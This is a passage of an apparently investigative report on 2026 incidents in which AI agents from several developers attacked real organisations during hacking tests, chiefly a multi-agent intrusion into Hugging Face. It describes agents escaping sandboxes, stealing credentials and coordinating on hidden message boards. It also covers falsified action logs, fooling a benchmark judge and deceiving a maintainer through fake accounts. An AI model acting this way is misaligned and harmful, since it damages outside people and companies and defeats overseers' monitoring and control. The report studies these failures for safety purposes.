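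SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned a maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent denied it and used another fake account to contradict him, but a maintainer rejected the code. The agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

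The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempts from succeeding. AISI's job is to test dangerous AI, but it had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, so claim 3 held there for about three days.

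Some of the agents had received the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible unless they went outside its intended scope. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents with the correct instructions also took unsanctioned actions. Another possible cause is a gap in the rules. OpenAI, which published its own account because Sol was involved, says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The instructions did not explain what the agents could do on the open internet.

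It is also unclear whether the agents knew that they were dealing with real people. AISI describes the evidence as mixed. Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). An agent that mistakes a real person for part of an exercise can do as much damage as one that does not care, but better information about what is real could stop only the first.

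### Testing Astra in a simulation

AISI could study the same behaviour more safely by simulating the internet as well. On 28 September 2026, it published results from a test in which Astra could attack simulated open-source projects, again with OpenAI's filters off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task and proposed an attack on targets outside the scope of the test. It studied a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and created false identities. It then made harmless contributions to win the trust of a simulated reviewer, who approved the malicious code.

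Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The gap between Astra and Sol is hard to judge because the article does not give the number of runs. The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They are also consistent with 7 attacks in 24 runs by Astra and 1 in 16 by Sol, in which case chance would be a plausible explanation.

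These figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's propensity to attack and its ability to succeed. Suppose both models started an attack in 35% of their runs. Astra would reach 29.2% by completing five out of six, while Sol would reach 6.3% by completing fewer than one in five. Astra is the more capable model. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra finished all 11 of its uninterrupted runs on Zero Energy, a newer AISI cyber range with stronger security and no planted way in, while Sol finished none. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI ran those tests without internet access.

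Differences in skill can't explain why Astra attacked at all. AISI tightened the instructions so that Astra could attack only local systems that AISI listed by name. Astra still sometimes carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target, according to Help Net Security. This is stronger evidence for claim 2 than the July incident is, because the gap in the rules was much smaller.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is an improvement if somebody reads the request and can refuse. Nobody was there to do that in this test, and nobody would be at a company that runs its agents unattended overnight.

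AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently. This could have raised the rate if Astra saw no harm in attacking fake targets, or lowered it if Astra suspected a safety test and behaved more cautiously. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded that Astra might also attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

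### Why OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking

OpenAI reached a much more favourable conclusion about Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol.

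Both results can be right, since the tests involve different temptations and count different things. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests a more worrying explanation, that OpenAI may have trained away the particular failures it knew about without fixing their underlying cause. Astra would then do well on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident and badly on one modelled on a different incident. The essay also cites an earlier AISI result, in which Astra performed malicious actions in up to 12% of runs when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope.

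The measured rate for one model is 0%, up to 12%, or 29.2%, depending on the test. Each rate describes the model in a particular situation, so none of them is the probability of claim 2 in the chain. OpenAI's 0% result is reassuring mainly about situations that resemble its test.

### An impossible task and a real website

In October 2026, the organisation Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task, and they began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, for weaknesses, which falls short of breaking in. Epoch could not confirm which model the agents were using, so the episode is weak evidence about any particular model. It is more useful as another example of what agents may do when they cannot finish a task legitimately and can reach the open internet. It also shows that, even after a summer of similar incidents, an experiment can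 involve outsiders who have not agreed to take part.

### Did the experiments manufacture the behaviour?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets. AISI had connected them to the internet and switched off the filters that would normally stop them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, by contrast, blames the wording of the task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he argues that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. He compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

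If they are right, an experiment may reveal little about agents in normal use. A researcher who wants to see a break-in can keep adding pressure and removing obstacles until one happens. The experiments share some unusual conditions, but no single condition explains every result.

The most common condition in these experiments is an impossible task. Trajectory Labs set one deliberately, and AISI sometimes did so by mistake. The request about MegaCorp's chief executive was also impossible within the rules, since the agents had no right to read the report. This fits the argument about training, which predicts the strongest push towards break-ins when honest attempts almost always fail. Such tasks also come up in ordinary work. People regularly ask for things they are not allowed to have, often without knowing it, so an agent that meets a locked folder at work is in much the same position as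 MegaCorp's analyst.

Orders never to give up strongly influenced the outcome at MegaCorp, where the analyst stopped at first and continued only because the lead agent insisted. AISI's instructions were milder. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, they included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Irregular argues that such wording is common because it makes agents more successful at their normal tasks. If so, the pressure in its experiment is realistic, though its instructions also told an agent to be "ruthless" with its subordinates, which few managers would do.

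Missing safeguards matter most in AISI's tests, because AISI switched off filters designed to block this kind of behaviour. A customer using Mythos 5 or Astra would be much less likely to see it. But developers often test models without the filters, and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during such tests. Irregular's agents used models already on public sale, so the lack of filters cannot explain what happened at MegaCorp.

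### What happens in routine work

OpenAI has the best figures on routine tasks, where nobody was trying to provoke a failure. It simulated how Astra and Sol would handle 54,218 tasks of the kind its own staff give to Codex, its programming agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites the system card's count of 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A serious flag means the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Unauthorised access is only one kind of behaviour that could fit this definition.

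Astra therefore did something seriously objectionable in about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol in about one in 740. These rates are hundreds of times lower than Astra's rate of attack in AISI's simulation or Sol's rate in OpenAI's test of difficult and impossible tasks. So the objection is largely right about frequency, and applying the experimental rates to ordinary office work would be a mistake.

The behaviour also occurs in routine tasks, so the objection does not show that it is an artefact. At Astra's rate, a million tasks a day would produce more than 600 serious cases daily. Most would presumably be far less harmful than a supply-chain attack, and the simulation cannot show how many would involve breaking into anything. OpenAI cautions that the models may have recognised that the tasks were simulated, and that the results may not carry over to other settings.

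A few reports also come from real use. Irregular cites a case from February 2026 in which a programming agent was trying to stop a web server and was asked for a password. It found and used another way to get full control of the machine. In another case, a model doing routine work took credentials it found on the system, including one it knew belonged to somebody else. Both agents had ordinary tasks and no instruction to attack. The first case comes from a Reddit post, and neither case shows how often agents do this.

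These results suggest that agents rarely break into systems unprompted during routine work, but do so much more often when they are stuck, under pressure and able to reach something that would help. A company that runs enough agents will put some of them in that position by accident.

### The dispute over "going rogue"

Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objects to describing any of this as "going rogue" because he thinks the systems are doing what they were trained to do. Calling a system "rogue" suggests that it turned against its makers, which shifts blame away from the people who trained it and set it to work.

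The experiments support his view of the agents' motives. MegaCorp's analyst broke into the wiki to answer an employee's question, then returned the answer. AISI concluded that its agents attacked real people to complete their assigned task. The agents did not try to escape their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, as one might expect if they wanted power for its own sake. This behavior fits the reward-hacking account of claim 2 better than instrumental convergence, although the tests were short and gave the agents little reason to seek lasting power.

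But developers also train their models to stay within limits, and OpenAI advertises that Astra does this well. When Astra attacked a target that its instructions had ruled out, it did something that one part of its training encouraged and another part was meant to prevent. "Going rogue" is a poor description of its motive, but saying that it did what it was trained to do ignores the failure of the training meant to restrain it.

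The results on routine tasks were similarly mixed. Astra got less than half as many serious flags as Sol, which would be expected if break-ins and other serious misbehaviour come from training and better training reduces them. But the two models got almost exactly the same number of less serious flags.

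## The investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. There are three main accounts of what happened. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and followed it with a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI wrote a technical report on what its agents did and why its safeguards failed. The third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

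### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began with training tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using several online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. One of the few tools the agent could reach was Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog for storing software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without internet access. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the documents, but it left a file there.

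Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that other agents might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could use it without exploiting a flaw.

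By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. In a separate experiment on the same day, agents used leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to put files and a small program on Hugging Face's website. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

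On 26 June, agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark exploited another unknown flaw and made themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network and raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run.

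The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July. While repairing it, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator access. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw, reported it to JFrog and rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how important the message board was, or even that it existed. The staff who investigated the June alert had known about it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

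### A new message board within a day

OpenAI then started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC). By that afternoon, they had found a new way to leave messages in Artifactory. OpenAI notes that the research model was training while the earlier message board existed. So it may have learned that such a board was worth looking for.

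The board that most agents eventually used began at about 23:00. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible because the program it was attacking discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. It had noticed other agents using Artifactory and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

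On 9 July, agents broke out of the sandbox and got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting Artifactory again. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on the open internet, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal said its own platform remained secure. The next day, an agent found 14 credentials of Hugging Face users in a public data set and shared them on the board.

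JFrog later fixed the flaws in Artifactory. It credited OpenAI with eight of them in its release notes, according to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

### Inside Hugging Face

At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent used a specially prepared data set to make a Hugging Face server reveal some of its secrets, including credentials. Another agent repeated the attack and posted instructions. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been working on Hugging Face, but the share soon rose above 90%. Around 700 agents took part in all.

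At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face worker, a machine that processes data sets for the live service. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together). They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

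On 13 July, an agent changed the code in one of these private collections and opened a draft proposal to adopt the change, but the change never became part of Hugging Face's software. If it had, and other companies had installed that software, the break-in could have become a supply-chain attack. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data sets or with the packages it distributes. The only customer content the agents opened was five data sets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

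By then, the attack had already lost most of its force. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but do not know what. The other agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

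### Hugging Face's use of AI

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts, which connected several signals that pointed to the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, which it says took hours instead of days. The later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

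Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. A security team investigating an attack has to show the model real attack commands, and the filters could not tell the investigators from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The filters slowed down Hugging Face's investigation, even though the agents that attacked it were running without any. A company without a suitable model and computers ready might have lost much more time.

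Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again to ask the company to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found while investigating an attack on its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

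### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI had started investigating because agents were breaking into its own research network. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found a key and a program that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators again. This model was from the same family as Astra but had different final training.

OpenAI's monitoring tool noticed unusual activity shortly after noon, but the agents got much further before anyone stopped them:

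| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of them for the monitoring tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine on which Artifactory runs |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves a task it was supposed to be working on |
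| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI stopped the first runs five and a half hours after the alert. Agents had changed network settings, which may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The earlier agents had mostly stopped by 13 July, but six days later another model could still use what they had left behind. To end an incident like this, a company has to stop the agents and find every key, account and program they left.

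### Why the agents wanted to break in

The agents were trying to get a passing score on ExploitGym, which requires a secret code from the program under attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the code for any task without attacking anything. But they had read about the benchmark's AI judge and expected it to disqualify them for not using the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped to find out how the scoring worked from Hugging Face, which hosted material related to the benchmark.

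Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get around a judge that OpenAI had not included in its version of the test. An agent could have passed by submitting the code it had calculated.

OpenAI gives a simpler explanation: the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Scoring was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference still matters because an agent that learns how people check its work may be able to use that knowledge on other tasks.

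Both accounts agree that impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve using the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, because a model can sometimes get the secret code by using a different flaw.

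Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original program, copied it and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website had no way to do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and earned a reward. OpenAI found that both cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems increased over the training runs behind the incident. This is strong evidence for the reward-hacking account of claim 2.

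### How hundreds of agents divided the work

One agent did much of the organising on the board. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget of computing time, and PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to this agent on 9 July. The coordinator gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. It was less important in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents divided the work among groups by the specialisms people usually have, such as stealing credentials or exploring the network.

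The agents developed rules for working together. One agent would "own" a shared resource, and others could veto its plans or ask it to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. One volunteered to crash its own machine so the group could see what would happen, and it never came back. The others warned against repeating the experiment. Coordinators also had "recruiters" look for agents with little computing time left and press them to take part in such tests.

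Agents that valued their own survival above all would probably not have done this. Several of the volunteers believed they could no longer get a good score, so they had little to lose. They may also have cooperated out of habit. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams using an official messaging tool, and it thinks they carried this behavior over to the improvised board.

Cooperation made the attack much more effective. One agent found both the credentials and the first way into the server, another ran the first command on a worker, and hundreds of others could build on each success. An isolated agent would have had to do all of this itself. The calculation of how much shared findings improve an attacker's odds assumes this kind of cooperation, and these agents cooperated even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

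### Why they joined although they knew it was out of scope

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one particular flaw in the program they were attacking. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside those limits, and some asked themselves whether attacking it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task.

One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others wanted to help the group or hoped to find something useful, often without a clear idea of how Hugging Face could help them. A quarter of the sample of 100 had received a direct assignment from another agent. Messages from other agents may have worked much like orders from a user, since the models had been trained to collaborate.

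Ethical concerns sometimes limited what the agents did. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another had credentials that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and decided not to do either, but continued the attack. A third asked the board about emailing the owner of a private data set to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person.

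More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators found at most six that considered it, and some of those decided that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it.

Running nearly all the agents on the same model probably contributed to this, because the reasons that persuaded one agent persuaded most of the others.

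### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back to look at more data. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to their authors, and from this estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

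Three people could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even if each had contained only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves.

These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described the draft change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but say they might not have noticed if it was. The account of the main events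 is more reliable than the statistics about motives, because Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed the events separately from technical records.

The records of the agents' actions were not entirely reliable either, because some agents learned to falsify parts of them. Wijk and colleagues found agents making small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors.

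OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. They say they noted every other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they considered that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their findings, but readers cannot judge how much this concern affected the report's tone.

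The scope of the investigation was a more important limit. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's own account is the only source for those events. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

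That last question matters most for the scenario, and the evidence is mixed. The agents stopped short of emailing a stranger, but almost none objected to breaking into a company. Testing the research model could show how it behaves when an attack would cause serious damage, but OpenAI had shut it down and did not let investigators use it.

The accounts also differ on smaller points. OpenAI counts 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. These differences and the dispute about motives don't change the main course of events.

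### What the incident means for the five claims

The incident supports claim 1, that agents can find serious flaws and use them. Without human guidance, the agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and moved through the live systems of a technology company. They also benefited from other people's mistakes, such as credentials left in public places. OpenAI describes the targets as "hardened", but they may not have been as well protected as a national payment system.

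It also supports claim 2, that agents attack without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. It is harder to say how often this would happen elsewhere. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that attacked were at most 3.5% of them. But nearly all the agents that were already using the board joined the attack, so the overall rate may be low only because most agents never found the board. OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. In early results, attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. That is encouraging for ordinary use, though OpenAI designed the test after the incident and with this kind of failure in mind.

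Claim 3 held at OpenAI but not at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but decision-makers did not understand what it could lead to. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the staff on duty had decided not to act. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion, understood how serious it was and cut the agents off.

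The agents did not spread widely enough to satisfy claim 4. They reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's research network and a few outside accounts, but not a large number of organisations. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The worm could run on every computer it infected, but none of the three accounts of the incident describes an agent copying its own model to an outside machine. The agents could therefore continue only as long as OpenAI's computers kept running them.

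Claim 5 did not hold either, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion within three days. The harm was far below both of OpenAI's thresholds for a catastrophe. This was not a loss of control under the stricter definition, because people were able to stop the agents once they knew what was happening.

The defenders deserve only part of the credit. The agents were looking for information about a test and had no reason to destroy anything, although some had credentials that would have let them delete Hugging Face's machines. Most of the leading agents had also already stopped on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut off the rest, and nobody has explained why they stopped.

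## Other cases in which AI agents entered real systems unasked

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Over the next three months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI confirmed further cases in which their agents had entered or misused outside systems without anyone intending it. The agents mostly used simpler methods than at Hugging Face, and most of the cases did little damage. The cases are mainly relevant to claim 2, that agents break in unasked, and to claim 3, because developers often found out only months later.

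### Anthropic's four break-ins

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that Anthropic had found by the next day. All three happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, the company behind the MegaCorp experiment. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden flag. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Its instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the filters against hacking were off.

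In one exercise, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later account, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

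Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software written in Python, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and it thought that getting one required a phone number, which it needed money for. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for payment services, but failed, and eventually found a free email provider that worked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the live database of the company that owned the system, which the agent had not known about when it published the package.

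In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it noticed that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

Anthropic found in August that its review had missed some runs with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had been unable to abort its task carried out a fourth break-in. Anthropic disclosed this case in September, after widening its search to about 481 million transcripts. The wider search found no other case as serious as these four.

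### Whether the models thought it was a simulation

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up. It argued that the models had attacked real companies because they believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. By September it no longer trusted this explanation, because it had taken the models' written reasoning at face value. Further experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had tended towards whatever conclusion let it continue.

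Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of commands the model had run during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then edited the record of the run to make it more obvious that the systems were real, and let the model continue from there. Just before the model committed to the malicious package, the edits raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour barely changed, and it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way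 to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

Reminders of the rules also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a message listing what was in scope immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the message came three steps earlier. The whole run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated only at the start might have had little effect by the end. These experiments are limited because the model was continuing a run in which it had already misbehaved, and because Anthropic relied on AI graders to classify most of the results.

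Reducing recklessness requires different training as well as better information about what is real. Anthropic had used such training for one of two versions of Mythos 5, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It chose the other version because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has not found a single root cause.

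Another Anthropic experiment supports the reward-hacking account of claim 2. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agent could not complete its task honestly. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. The exploits were easy by design, so the gap probably reflects the models' tendency to attack more than their skill.

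### Meta, Google and OpenAI in the same firm's tests

Irregular also tested models for Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the same kind of configuration error affected them. Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, NPR's Huo (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who says that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, made changes to the other company's internal systems. Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

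OpenAI disclosed a case of its own the same day. A fictional target again shared its name with a real website, which the model then exploited, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, one company had the same name as the test's fictional target, and Gemini got in by guessing a password. In the other two cases, it searched the web for the target's name and found other companies' credentials in public collections of code. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Stopping was clearly better than what Opus 4.7 did, though Gemini had already broken in by then.

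### Public and government websites

Some agents caused trouble on systems they could legitimately access. In May, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks discovered that they could edit public wikis and used them to exchange thousands of messages over several weeks. After outside researchers revealed this in September, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites. According to Willison, it found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Three of the researchers also reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

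OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. On 20 September, another of its agents got past restrictions on its internet access. There was also a breach involving an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet.

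Anthropic published more cases on 9 October. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that they came from internal use as well as tests. In one case, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph had been taken. It could not click through a government property map as a person would, so it used access tokens it had found to query the map's server directly. In another, it obtained a token from a state agency's website to download data without paying the required fee.

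Other agents only filled in forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to perform example tasks on random web pages. After finding a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police an invented tip. Another model could not use the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Claude also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

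Sources disagree about when most of these applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all of them in 2026. The official's dates are probably more reliable, since the department received the forms.

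Submitting a public form is not a break-in, and these cases are weak evidence of hacking skill. The use of the access tokens is closer to the scenario, because Mythos 5 used them to get around a limit that the website's owner had set.

### How long developers took to find out

The table covers the cases with the clearest dates.

| Date | Developer and model | Assigned task | Outside contact intended? | Time until the developer knew | Harm |
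|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking exercise | No | About 7 months | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
| April–July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking exercise | No | Under 4 months | Stolen credentials, exposed data, deleted records |
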